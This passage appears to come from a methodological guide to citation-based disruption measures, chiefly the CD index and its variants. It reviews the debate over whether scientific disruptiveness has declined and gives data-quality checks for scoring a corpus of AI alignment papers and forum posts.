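The no-k variant leaves N_R (which some authors write as k) out of the denominator, so the score no longer depends on how widely cited the references are. Suppose the focal paper had also cited a general machine-learning paper that 50,000 other later papers cite, and that none of the focal paper's 50 citing papers cited that work. This extra reference would reduce the CD index from 0.10 to 0.0002, but the no-k score would stay at 0.20. The variant also removes the perverse effect of N_R on negative scores, and it is easier to compute because the analyst needs the reference lists only of papers that cite the focal paper.

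However, the no-k variant cannot show whether the rest of the field noticed the focal paper. If one later paper cites the focal paper but none of its references, and 400 others cite only its references, the CD index is about 0.002 but the no-k score is 1. Any paper with a single citation scores either 1 or -1 under this variant. An analyst who wants to keep N_R could count only documents inside the alignment corpus. This would remove most of the 50,000, but the score would then depend on where she drew the field's boundary.

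The original index treats a paper that cites one of the ten references in passing the same as a paper that cites all ten. The variant DI_l addresses this by counting a paper in N_B only if it cites at least l of the references. A citing paper below this threshold drops out of the calculation rather than moving to N_F. Setting l to 1 gives the original index, and the usual alternative is 5. Leibel and Bornmann (2025) note that in several validation studies DI_5 performed at least as well as the original and often better.

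The threshold is arbitrary, though, and raising it can never lower a score, because it only removes papers that count as -1. A score of zero therefore means different things at different thresholds. In a sample of 108,322 papers published between 2000 and 2005, Leibel and Bornmann found an average score of -0.0056 with l = 1 and 0.0026 with l = 5, with the sign changing between l = 3 and l = 4. Both averages are tiny, but they make the average paper consolidating under the original index and disruptive under DI_5. A document with fewer than l references also cannot have a negative score, so a forum post that links to three earlier posts could never count as consolidating under DI_5.

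The last variant, mCD, multiplies the CD index by the number of citations to the focal paper. Funk and Owen-Smith introduced it because the CD index describes the direction of an invention's effect but not its size. For example, counts of 3, 2 and 5 give the same CD index as counts of 30, 20 and 50, which is 0.10, but the mCD scores are 0.5 and 5 respectively.

mCD can mislead because citation counts vary far more than CD scores do. Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* that a highly cited work with a CD index near zero can appear extremely disruptive. For example, a paper with 2,000 citations and a CD index of 0.01 has an mCD of 20, while a paper with 20 citations and a CD index of 0.9 has an mCD of only 18. Alignment benchmarks and surveys can gain citations quickly, so it is better to report the CD index and the citation count side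 by side.

The choice of threshold, citation window and statistical method can reverse a finding. Wu, Wang and Evans concluded that small teams produce more disruptive papers than large ones, and a later study found the opposite. Leibel and Bornmann varied these choices across 320 versions of the analysis on their own sample. Larger teams had significantly lower scores in 222 versions and significantly higher scores in 38. Raising the threshold from 1 to 5 changed the estimated effect of team size about four and a half times as much as extending the window from five years to all citations up to 2023. Someone who scores alignment papers should therefore choose the threshold before seeing the results, and report results for other thresholds as a check.

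### The index as a measure of betweenness

The CD index is closely related to betweenness centrality, a much older measure from network science. The betweenness of a node is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption*, Gebhart and Funk (2023) worked out the relation for the neighbourhood of the focal paper, its references and the later papers that cite any of them.

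In this neighbourhood, the relevant paths run from each later paper back to each of the ten references:

1. A paper in N_F cites none of the references, so it can reach them only through the focal paper. All ten of its paths pass through it, and the 30 papers contribute 300.
2. A paper in N_B reaches some references directly and the others through the focal paper. Suppose the 20 papers make 50 direct citations to the references. Of their 200 possible paths, the remaining 150 pass through the focal paper.
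3. A paper in N_R does not cite the focal paper, so none of its paths pass through it.

The 100 later papers could have had at most 1,000 paths through the focal paper, and 450 exist, so its betweenness is 0.45.

Treating every paper in N_B as if it cited all ten references removes the 150 paths and lowers the betweenness to 300 / 1,000 = 0.30, which is the disruption share from earlier. Subtracting N_B's share of the later papers, 0.20, then gives a CD index of 0.10. Gebhart and Funk stress that the index is "not simply a scaled version" of betweenness. The amount subtracted differs from paper to paper, so the CD index and betweenness can rank the same papers differently.

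The relation is useful because betweenness works on a network of any size, whereas the CD index uses only papers one citation away from the focal paper or its references. If later researchers cite a refined follow-up instead of the original, the CD index misses the original's influence. In alignment, this could easily happen to a forum post whose idea became widely known through a later paper. *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports a similar objection from the developers of a newer measure, which represents each paper by its position in the whole network.

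Gebhart and Funk tested whether wider neighbourhoods identify award-winning work better. They used more than 630,000 papers from American Physical Society journals and picked out those that physicists had cited in their Nobel lectures. They ranked all papers by each measure, five and ten years after publication, and averaged the ranks of the Nobel papers. In the table, 0% is the top of the ranking and 50% is the middle.

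| Measure | Average rank after 5 years | Average rank after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| CD index | 45.7% | 40.9% |
| Citation count | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| Betweenness, within 1 step of the paper | 33.0% | 30.3% |
| Betweenness, within 3 steps | 19.4% | 13.1% |
| Betweenness, within 5 steps | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Betweenness, within 10 steps | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Betweenness, whole network | 3.6% | 3.3% |

Betweenness did much better with wider neighbourhoods. The CD index placed the Nobel papers only slightly above the middle. A plain citation count beat the CD index by a wide margin, and it beat betweenness for neighbourhoods of fewer than five steps. On the whole network, PageRank, which scores a paper by how often a random walk along citations reaches it, did about as well as betweenness.

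The CD index performed poorly partly because of how it was tested. Nobel committees reward importance, and an important paper can consolidate existing work. The 1995 paper that demonstrated Bose–Einstein condensation, for example, won a Nobel Prize for confirming an established theory. The individual ranks also support this explanation. After five years, the Nobel papers' ranks under the CD index had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, compared with about 29 for evenly spread ranks. This suggests that many Nobel papers were near the top or bottom of the ranking, so the average of 45.7% describes few of them.

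Betweenness scores computed over wide neighbourhoods may also be unstable. Gebhart and Funk found that scores at different widths agreed poorly, except at five and ten steps, and they suspect that small changes in the network can shift the scores abruptly. This would be a serious weakness in alignment research, where databases omit many references and most forum posts. An analyst who uses betweenness should delete a few per cent of the links at random, recompute the scores and check whether the same papers stay at the top.

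### Reading a score

A CD index of 0.10 means that, among the later papers that cite the focal paper or its references, the share that cite it but none of its references is ten percentage points larger than the share that cite both. It does not show whether the paper is correct, useful or widely read, and researchers disagree about whether such a score shows that an idea has displaced earlier ones. Two scores are comparable only if the analyst used the same window, variant and corpus for both. Even then, it helps to print N_F, N_B and N_R next to each score.

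A field's average score is a poor test of whether its advances come mainly from a few papers. Suppose all 100 papers in one field score 0.02, while in another field five papers score 0.78 and the other 95 score -0.02. Both fields average 0.02, but only the second has the small disruptive group that the concentrated account predicts. An average also gives a paper with one citation the same weight as a paper with a thousand.

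The analyst should look instead at the whole distribution, especially the papers with the highest scores. A high score alone is not enough, because a paper with N_F = 8, N_B = 1 and N_R = 0 already scores 0.78. Five such papers would score far above the rest of the field with only 45 citations between them, too few to show that the field depended on them.

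## Errors from missing references and long reference lists

A paper can also get a high score because a database has lost its references. As with the patent on the scanning tunnelling microscope, which cited no earlier patents, N_B and N_R are then both zero, and the formula becomes

CD = (N_F - 0) / (N_F + 0 + 0) = N_F / N_F = 1

A record without references gets the maximum disruption score if at least one paper cites it, and otherwise its score is undefined.

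Losing only some of the references can also raise the score. The focal paper in the running example has ten references, with N_F = 30, N_B = 20 and N_R = 50, and scores 0.10. Suppose a database records only five of the ten, and eight of the 20 papers in N_B cited only the missing five. Those eight now count towards N_F. If N_R also halves, the score becomes (38 - 12) / (38 + 12 + 25) = 0.35. Gaps in the citing papers' reference lists have a similar effect, because a later paper moves from N_B to N_F if the database keeps its link to the focal paper but loses its links to the earlier work.

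Errors of this kind can create a trend when they become rarer over time. If 10% of one year's cited papers have no recorded references, and so score 1, and the rest average 0.02, the average for the year is 0.118. If better databases have cut that share to 2% twenty years later and the rest still average 0.02, the average is 0.04. Disruptiveness then seems to have fallen by two-thirds, although only the record-keeping changed.

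### The dispute over declining disruptiveness

Critics believe something like this happened in the best-known study to use the index. In a 2023 *Nature* article, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who co-invented the index, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported that the average score had fallen steeply since 1945. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) puts the fall at around 90%. The three concluded that science and technology had really changed, and they attributed the decline partly to researchers' reliance on "a narrower set of existing knowledge" (quoted in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, 2023).

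Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that the study's histograms had no bar at 1, the maximum score. A bug in the plotting software had silently dropped the largest values, which hid 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents. The averages still included them, so the bug did not cause the decline. When Holst and colleagues removed these documents, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

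The original study used papers from Web of Science, whose records its authors were not allowed to share, so Holst and colleagues did much of their work on 39.9 million papers from SciSciNet, an open dataset. About 8.9 million of these scored 1, and 97% of those had no recorded references. The share of such papers fell over the decades, much as the average score did. The team checked the original PDFs of 100 of them, chosen at random, and found that 93 did have references. In a similar sample of 100 patents, 98 did.

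Park and his co-authors had tried to rule out changes in citation habits with a regression that controlled for the number of references. But the CD index jumps to 1 when a document has zero references, and the regression had no term for the jump. Holst and colleagues added a variable for whether a document had zero references. For the SciSciNet papers, this raised the share of variation in the index explained by the model from 15% to 95%. Most of the variation in that dataset therefore comes from whether the database recorded any references.

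The original study had also compared real citation networks with randomly rewired ones. Rewiring shuffles which document cites which, but keeps each document's publication year and its number of references and citations. Holst and colleagues found that the average score fell almost as much in the rewired networks as in the real ones. They explain that a record with no references before the shuffle still has none afterwards, so it still scores 1 if anyone cites it.

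*Nature* published a version of this critique on 12 August 2026, with a reply from the original authors, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the critics' university, gives the published title as "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", which is more cautious than the earlier title. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, also said that the correction does not mean science is becoming more groundbreaking, only that the 2023 study is not a reliable basis for saying it is becoming less so.

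In their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) dispute both the size of the effect and the quality of the critics' data. In a preprint version, they ran the critics' regression, including the variable for zero references, on the original Web of Science papers. The predicted score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That drop is close to the gap they report between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). For patents, the score fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010.

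They also found that, of the records in the critics' sample that they could match to another database, 20% were not research. The sample included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries, corrections and similar items, 1.5 million books and proceedings, and 254,000 reviews of products and artistic works. A title search found 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Curious George* picture books, which would not be expected to have reference lists. Such material fell from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010. The share of records with no references could therefore have fallen even if the recording of real papers had not improved.

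The PDF audit was open to a similar objection. Park and colleagues looked up the critics' 100 papers in Web of Science and found 48 of them. Web of Science had properly recorded the references of 45, and the original study had excluded the other three because two were not in English and one was not a research article. So the audit revealed serious errors in SciSciNet but none in the data behind the 2023 result.

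### What the evidence on each side establishes

Holst and colleagues have shown that missing references can produce a decline in the average disruption score without any change in research, and that records with missing references account for most of the visible decline in SciSciNet. Their evidence about Web of Science is weaker because, in the preprint, they had no reference counts for those papers and so removed every paper that scored 1. This also removed papers that do have references, but whose references were not cited by the later papers that cited them. If the share of such papers really fell, removing them would hide part of a real decline.

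But the original result still depends heavily on a small group of records. Papers that scored 1 made up 4.3% of the Web of Science sample. If the average of 0.040 that Park and colleagues report is for the same sample, these papers account for all of it, and the rest average slightly below zero. The raw average can't mean much until someone checks a random sample of the papers that scored 1 against their PDFs.

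Park and colleagues have shown that a decline remains after the exclusions their critics asked for. They also found one in SciSciNet, where the average paper dropped 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010 with these records excluded. The size of the decline is harder to establish. CD scores are so crowded around zero that a small change moves a paper past many others, and by their figures a difference of 0.082 separates the median paper from the 93rd percentile. The 0.082 is also an adjusted figure, so it depends on how well the regression accounts for everything else that changed in 65 years.

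One of Park and colleagues' new tests is less convincing than it looks. They argue that the critics should not have compared average CD scores in real and rewired networks, because rewiring largely preserves N_R, which pulls both averages in the same direction. They repeated the comparison with the no-k variant, which leaves out N_R, and found that the average fell in the real networks but stayed flat in the rewired ones. However, shuffled citations almost never connect a later paper to both the focal paper and its references, so nearly every paper in a rewired network scores close to 1. Records without references also score 1 under this variant. If these records became rarer, the average would fall in the real network and barely move in the rewired one, which is the same pattern. The comparison can therefore count against the critics' explanation only if the zero-reference records are removed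 first. A separate regression is better evidence. It controlled for both zero references and each paper's score in the rewired networks, and still showed a significant decline.

The two groups also disagree about whether the critique holds for the original Web of Science data. Holst told The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* that his team had reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and that the critique holds there. Funk told the magazine that Holst's team had done the reconstruction improperly. Outsiders cannot easily check because the database is closed, and Curry and Waltman declined to take a side in their article. They argued that open data would have made it much easier for each group to test the other's claims. Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* in October that the dispute was not fully resolved but that a compromise might be emerging.

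*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports that *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* found many citations missing at both the start and the end of the patent data and, after correcting for this, found rising disruptiveness in several areas of technology.

For alignment research, the critics' warning matters more than who is right about Web of Science. An analyst of alignment papers will almost certainly use open databases, and Borrego and Urbano found that most records in one of these, OpenAlex, have no references. In a corpus of a few thousand documents, fifty such records with one citation each could fill the top of the ranking. They would look like the small disruptive group that the concentrated account predicts.

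### Citation inflation

Disruption scores can be biased even when reference lists are complete. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) argue in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that scores drift towards zero as researchers cite more. In the data they used, the average paper had nine references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. The number of papers published each year also grew, and together these trends increased the number of citations by about 5% a year, doubling it every 13.6 years. Petersen et al. call this growth citation inflation, by analogy with an increase in the money supply.

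Their argument starts by rewriting the formula. Let R be the number of papers that cite only the references, divided by the number that cite the focal paper, so that R = N_R / (N_F + N_B). Then

CD = (no-k score) / (1 + R)

In the running example, the no-k score is 0.20 and R is 50/50 = 1, which gives 0.10. The no-k score always lies between -1 and 1, but R has no upper limit. A longer reference list gives later papers more ways to enter N_R and is more likely to include a famous work that thousands of papers cite.

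Growth in the number of papers roughly cancels out of this ratio, because a larger literature has more papers that cite the focal paper and more that cite its references, but growth in the length of reference lists does not. Petersen and colleagues found that R grew roughly in proportion to the average number of references and was far above 1 for nearly the whole period from 1945 to 2012. A fixed citation window does not help much, because it reduces the numerator and denominator by similar amounts.

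Dividing by 1 + R can shrink a score but cannot change its sign. Longer reference lists also affect the no-k score, because they give each citing paper more opportunities to cite something the focal paper cited. Suppose each citing paper has a 6% chance of citing any given one of the focal paper's references, independently of the others. The probability that it cites none of r references is then 0.94^r.

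| References in the focal paper | Citing papers that cite none of them | No-k score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 0.47 |
| 11 | 51% | 0.01 |
| 30 | 16% | -0.69 |

The focal paper's contribution and the behaviour of the people who cite it are the same in all three rows. Real citations are not independent, since a paper that cites one of the references is probably on the same topic and more likely to cite another. But the direction of the effect does not depend on assuming independence.

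Petersen and colleagues also ran a regression on three million papers from 1990 to 2009 that had between five and 50 references. With other variables held at their averages, going from five references to 50 lowered the CD index by about 0.06, which is most of the 0.082 decline that Park and colleagues defend. Park and colleagues' regression already controls for the number of references, so the first figure can't simply be subtracted from the second, but the comparison shows that their estimate depends heavily on getting that control right. In Petersen and colleagues' regression, going from one author to ten raised the index by about 0.01, contrary to the 2019 finding by Wu, Wang and Evans.

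### The small-team finding reversed

Large teams tend to write papers with longer reference lists, so the 2019 finding could reflect the length of those lists rather than team size. Huang and Xie (2026) make this argument in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, a preprint from October that other researchers have had little time to check. They used 47,134,871 OpenAlex papers published before 2020 that had at least one citation and at least five recorded references.

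They first reproduced the original result that the average CD index falls as teams grow. The index also falls steeply as reference lists lengthen, becomes negative at around 11 references, reaches its lowest point near 30 and then levels off just below zero. The curve has much the same shape for every team size, and the index varies much less with team size than with the length of the reference list. It depended on list length in a similar way in randomised networks, where no paper can have displaced another.

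To separate the two effects, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from the papers of larger teams until teams of every size had the same distribution of reference counts as single authors, who had the shortest lists. They then recomputed the scores for papers published before 1990, which are old enough for even the longest citation window, and averaged the results over 12 rounds of deletion. Before the deletions, the average score fell with team size in every window from two to 30 years, and also with no time limit, but afterwards it rose with team size in every window.

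This is strong evidence that the small-team advantage is not robust, but weaker evidence that large teams are more disruptive. Deleting references raises scores mechanically, as Huang and Xie acknowledge, and only the larger teams' papers had references deleted. Matching the reference counts does not fully solve this problem. A single author's ten references may all be close predecessors of the paper, while ten drawn at random from a large team's 30 will include more peripheral works, which later authors are less likely to cite along with the paper. The large team's paper would then score higher even if the two were equally disruptive.

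Reference counts matter for alignment research, where large teams write many of the experimental papers and one or two people usually write a conceptual post. An analyst who ignored reference counts could mistake a difference in citation habits for a difference between experiment and theory.

### Scoring one reference at a time

Huang and Xie's alternative to deleting references is a new measure, the One-Reference Disruption Index or 1D. For a focal paper and one of its references, r, it sorts later papers into the usual three groups but ignores all the other references:

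1D(r) = (N_F(r) - N_B(r)) / (N_F(r) + N_B(r) + N_R(r))

Here N_F(r) is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but not r, N_B(r) is the number that cite both, and N_R(r) is the number that cite r but not the focal paper. The 1D score is the average of 1D(r) over all the focal paper's references. To save computing time on millions of papers, Huang and Xie estimated it using 30 random draws from each reference list.

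In the running example, suppose that the 20 papers in N_B make 50 citations to the ten references, spread evenly, so that five of them cite each reference. Suppose also that each of the 50 papers in N_R cites just one reference, again spread evenly, which adds five more citing papers per reference. Then the value for every reference is (45 - 5) / (45 + 5 + 5) = 0.73, so the average is also 0.73, while the paper's CD index is only 0.10. The two numbers are on such different scales that comparing them directly would be misleading.

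The 1D score is an average over a paper's references, so an added reference doesn't enlarge one shared denominator as it does in the CD index. The extra reference to a machine-learning paper with 50,000 other citations, which cut the CD index to 0.0002, would lower the 1D score only from 0.73 to 0.66, because it is one of 11 references. Huang and Xie also define a version that weights each reference by its number of citations. In this example the machine-learning paper would have almost all the weight and the score would be about 0.003, so the unweighted version is better for a field that cites a lot of general machine learning. Their results below use the unweighted version.

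They tested both indices on 1,469 papers from six collections that experts had recognised as breakthroughs. For each collection, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen breakthrough scores higher than a randomly chosen paper from outside all six collections. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Collection | Papers scored | CD index | 1D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
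| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| *Physical Review* milestones (physics) | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

The CD index did worse than chance on two of the collections. It ranked a *Science* Breakthrough of the Year below an ordinary paper about three times out of four. The Test of Time awards are probably the closest match to alignment research, since computer-science conferences give them to papers that have proved influential years later. The CD index did barely better than chance on these papers.

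1D did well on every collection, but this may not be because it detects disruption. When few later papers cite any single reference together with the focal paper, 1D depends mainly on whether the focal paper has more citations than its references do. In the running example, reducing the focal paper's citations from 50 to five lowers its 1D score from 0.73 to 0.40, even though each reference is still cited by one in ten of the papers that cite the focal paper. Award-winning breakthroughs usually have many citations, while a great many of the tens of millions of papers they were compared with have hardly any.

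Huang and Xie checked that the number of references alone could not have produced the result, and it scored only between 0.31 and 0.65. The number of citations would be a much stronger alternative explanation, since Gebhart and Funk found that citation counts rank Nobel papers far above the average paper. The most useful test for alignment would compare breakthroughs with equally cited papers from the same year and field. If 1D still separated the two groups, it would be measuring something that citation counts don't.

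The Turing Award result also rests on few papers. Only 38 of the original 79 were left after the exclusions. Across all six collections, 267 papers were not in OpenAlex and 140 had fewer than five references there. These exclusions may be especially likely to remove important early work in computer science.

Disruption increases with team size under the new measure, from an average of 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The increase appears in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive, since large teams may differ in their topics and resources. They also note that 1D still varies with the number of references, although it no longer mechanically penalizes long lists.

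### Checks for an alignment dataset

An analyst should remove every record with no references before computing any scores, and report the number removed for each year and source. Otherwise, a gradual improvement in the database could look like a trend in the field. Some of these records will be accurate, because some papers cite nothing. Park and colleagues point out that this is true of the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement and Dennis Gabor's first paper on holography. But the formula gives papers without references a score of 1 whatever their influence, so it is better to list them separately and judge them by reading them. Forum posts that contain no links belong on the same list.

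A higher minimum reference count removes more faulty records but also more genuine papers. Huang and Xie's threshold of five references excluded 11% of otherwise eligible papers, and a threshold of ten would have excluded 25%. In a small corpus, it makes sense to try both thresholds and check whether the same documents rank highest.

The next step is to compare the database with the PDFs. A random sample of 100 zero-reference records will give a rough estimate of the share that are errors. If 93 have references, as in Holst and colleagues' audit, the true share is probably between 86% and 97%. The analyst should also check every paper near the top of the ranking, because missing references push papers there and the evidence for the concentrated account would come from those papers. For these, it is worth counting the references in the PDF, since a test for zero would miss a record that lists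 only six of 60. Looking up the same papers in a second database can show whether the first is at fault, as it did for 45 of the 48 papers that Park and colleagues found in Web of Science.

Once the records are sound, each paper needs a fair comparison group. A paper with 12 references should be compared with papers from the same year that have perhaps 10 to 14 references and, if there are enough of them, a similar number of citations. For example, a score of 0.15 looks exceptional in a field that averages 0.01, but not if papers with equally short reference lists average 0.13. Matching papers avoids the bias that comes from randomly deleting references. Matching also matters for comparisons over time, since early papers may score higher than recent ones only because their reference lists are shorter.

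Reshuffled networks provide a second comparison. The analyst picks two citations at random, from A to B and from C to D, and swaps their targets so that A cites D and C cites B, provided that neither paper ends up citing a later paper or the same paper twice. After many thousands of swaps, she recomputes the scores, and she repeats the procedure to get a range of chance scores for each paper. Park, Leahey and Funk used ten rewired networks in 2023, but a corpus of a few thousand documents is small enough to rewire a thousand times.

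The usual summary is a z-score, which is the observed score minus the average chance score, divided by the standard deviation of the chance scores. If a paper scores 0.10 and its chance scores average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, its z-score is -4. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the same gap of 0.20 gives a z-score of -10. Holst and colleagues think a shrinking standard deviation explains the falling z-scores in the 2023 study, so the analyst should report the gap as well.

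Full reshuffling also mixes unrelated subjects. Interpretability papers end up citing work on AI governance, and almost no later paper cites both a focal paper and its references, so nearly every real paper looks consolidating by comparison. Swapping citations only between papers on the same research agenda keeps more of the field's structure and gives a stricter test of whether a paper's score is unusual.

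## Errors in a small, young literature of preprints and forum posts

Matching papers and reshuffling citations cannot add documents that are missing from the network, or citations that a recent paper has not had time to collect. Both gaps are common in alignment research, where the literature is young and much of it consists of preprints and forum posts. These gaps and four related problems can distort disruption scores. In the examples below, numbers without a named source are invented for illustration. Most of the examples start from the running example of N_F = 30, N_B = 20 and N_R = 50, which gives a CD index of 0.10.

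### Ancestors missing from the database

Suppose one of the focal paper's ten references is a forum post. All 20 papers in N_B cite the post and none of the other nine references, and so do 20 of the 50 papers in N_R. If the database does not index the post, the papers in N_B seem to cite only the focal paper, so they move to N_F. The 20 papers in N_R no longer cite anything in the calculation and drop out. The score becomes

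(50 - 0) / (50 + 0 + 30) = 0.625

In the earlier example, losing five of the ten references raised the score only to 0.35. If only one reference is missing, the size of the error depends on how many later papers cite the missing document. A check for records without references won't catch this error, because the other nine references are still there.

Leibel and Bornmann's review reports an example from a literature of 165 papers on "sleeping beauties", which are papers that attract attention only long after publication. Deleting one highly cited work from a paper's reference list changed the paper's disruption score from -0.541 to -0.176, while deleting less cited references had little or no effect.

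A database that leaves out a whole type of document can distort disruption scores across an entire field. The review also reports that 27.5% of papers in the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index scored exactly 1, compared with less than 2% in four of five fields in Web of Science. The Chinese index does not normally record citations to English-language publications, so a paper that cites only English work seems to have no predecessors. In a database of alignment papers that omits forum posts, a paper that formalised an idea from a forum could likewise look like the idea's origin, which would wrongly favour the concentrated account.

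The choice of database matters less for well-indexed journal articles. Pasin and Sixt (2023, *Dimensions*) recomputed the disruption scores of three famous papers using the Dimensions database and compared them with published scores from other sources. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scored 0.60 instead of 0.52, and the other two scores also differed by about 0.1 or less.

An analyst can correct this by adding the missing documents by hand, at least for the papers with the highest scores. The analyst finds the unmatched references in the focal paper's PDF, then checks which of the 50 papers that cite the focal paper also cite those references. In the example, this returns 20 papers to N_B and lowers the score to (30 - 20) / (30 + 20 + 30) = 0.125. The 20 papers still missing from N_R would be much harder to find, but they affect only the denominator.

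Some influences are never cited. An author may learn an idea from a forum post but cite only the later paper on it, perhaps because reviewers expect papers. If that later paper is the focal paper, it gets a high disruption score even when the citation data are complete. To detect this, the analyst has to read the focal paper and ask people who were working in the field at the time.

### References to general machine learning

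Now suppose the focal paper has an eleventh reference, a general machine-learning paper on the architecture of language models. Ten of the 30 papers in N_F also cite it, as do 10,000 papers that were not in the calculation before. The ten move to N_B and the 10,000 join N_R:

(20 - 30) / (20 + 30 + 10,050) = -0.001

The score shrinks almost to zero, as in the earlier example with 50,000 outside papers, but this time the ten papers that moved also change its sign. The no-k variant avoids the shrinkage but still changes sign, falling from 0.20 to -0.20. The focal paper now counts as consolidating because some papers that cite it use the same architecture and also cite that architecture's paper. A case study in Leibel and Bornmann's review concludes that, by this measure, "it is difficult for a focal paper to disrupt highly cited predecessors".

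Counting only citing papers within the alignment corpus can reduce N_R. Suppose all 100 later papers in the running example belong to that corpus, along with 150 of the 10,000.

| Version | N_F | N_B | N_R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten references | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.10 |
| Eleventh reference added, all citing papers | 20 | 30 | 10,050 | -0.001 |
| Eleventh reference added, alignment papers only | 20 | 30 | 200 | -0.04 |
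| Eleventh reference added, no-k variant | 20 | 30 | left out | -0.20 |

Counting only alignment papers tests whether alignment researchers stopped citing the focal paper's predecessors once they had the focal paper. Counting all papers tests whether citation habits changed across machine learning, and one alignment paper is very unlikely to change those habits when 10,000 other papers cite the same reference. The restricted count is therefore the better main measure for comparing the concentrated and diffuse accounts. However, it leaves out influence outside the field. A training method that began in alignment and spread to commercial model development could lose most of its citing papers, so the full count is worth reporting too.

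An analyst who restricts the data to a corpus of alignment papers should restrict only the citing papers. The earliest alignment papers had very little alignment research to cite, so if the analyst also removed references from outside the corpus, many of them would have no references left and would score 1. The field would then seem to become less disruptive as its literature grew.

Another option, described by Leibel and Bornmann, is to exclude a fixed percentage of the most cited references before scoring, usually the top 3%. Here, excluding the architecture paper would restore the score to 0.10. But a percentage rule ignores subject, so it could also remove a heavily cited alignment paper, and the analyst may want to know whether later work displaced that paper. An exclusion list of general architectures, datasets and training techniques, fixed before scoring, is easier to defend.

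Authors could also influence the index by not citing such works. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* that the index rewards papers for taking little from well-established research. An alignment paper that omits the standard machine-learning citations tends to score further from zero than an otherwise identical paper that includes them.

### Papers with few citations

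Disruption scores based on few citations are unreliable. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that three later papers are enough for a score of 0.33.

The no-k variant has a simple formula for this uncertainty. Suppose n papers cite the focal paper, and each independently has a probability p of citing none of its references. The standard deviation of the score is then

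2 × √(p(1 - p) / n)

The 2 appears because moving one paper from N_B to N_F changes the score by 2/n. If p is 0.6, as in the running example, the expected score is 0.20.

| Citing papers | Standard deviation | Range containing about 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | -0.41 to 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.14 | -0.07 to 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.14 to 0.26 |

With 50 citations, the focal paper in the running example is not clearly disruptive. It would need about 93 citations for the range to exclude zero. The CD index has the same problem. If the 100 later papers used to compute it are independent draws, its score of 0.10 has a standard deviation of 0.07.

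The formula treats the citing papers as a sample, even if the analyst has counted every one. This is reasonable, because a slightly different set of authors could easily have cited the paper and produced a different score. The formula also assumes that the citing papers are independent, which is harder to defend because alignment researchers work in a fairly small number of groups and colleagues often reuse each other's reference lists. If the 50 citing papers came from ten groups of five, and the papers within each group all had the same citation pattern, the effective sample would be ten and the standard deviation 0.31. The analyst can allow for this by resampling whole research groups when estimating the range.

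Noise is especially misleading at the top of a ranking. Among 1,000 papers with ten citations each and no tendency towards disruption or consolidation (p = 0.5), about 11 would have a no-k score of at least 0.8 by chance. An analyst could mistake these papers for support for the concentrated account.

Noise can also increase the share of papers with positive scores. If p is 0.4, the expected no-k score is -0.20. About 35% of such papers would score above zero with three citations, but only about 2% would with 101. This may partly explain a pattern Larrègue and Gingras found when they re-examined the data from a 2026 article in *Science*. The share of articles with a positive disruption score was 57.5% in Iraq and 56% in Nigeria, but only 26.9% in China. The ten countries with the highest shares averaged 1,836 publications, compared with 27,196 for the ten with the lowest, although the correlation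 across all countries was weak (-0.21).

Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the circumstances of small or underfunded research systems, or that authors in these systems replace widely cited international references with local ones. Missing references could have the same effect. Chance alone cannot explain a share above half, because noise would not push it that high if papers generally tended towards consolidation. Still, a small field can have a high share of disruptive papers for reasons unrelated to its ideas, so a higher share in alignment than in machine learning would be weak evidence that alignment is more disruptive.

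A common remedy is to require a minimum number of citations. Some studies in Leibel and Bornmann's review required ten, but the standard deviation at ten citations is still 0.31. A much higher minimum would remove most of the modest papers that the diffuse account is about.

Shrinkage keeps these papers but pulls their scores towards the field's average. Before computing each score, the analyst adds a fixed number of imaginary citations, split in the field's usual proportions. Suppose 40% of citing papers in the field cite only the focal paper. If she adds 20 imaginary citations, eight go to N_F and 12 to N_B. A paper with N_F = 9 and N_B = 1 then falls from 0.80 to 0.13, but one with N_F = 900 and N_B = 100 falls only to 0.78. The 20 is arbitrary here, but she can estimate a suitable number from how much scores vary among papers with similar citation counts.

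### Papers too recent for a full window

Scores can change considerably as a paper ages. In an example from Pasin and Sixt, the calculation includes two later papers after one year and five after two years, and the score falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Of four real papers that Leibel and Bornmann describe, one reached a stable score quickly, and the 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation took five years. The scores of the other two had apparently not fully settled after 15 years. The researchers who tracked these papers recommend a citation window of at least three years.

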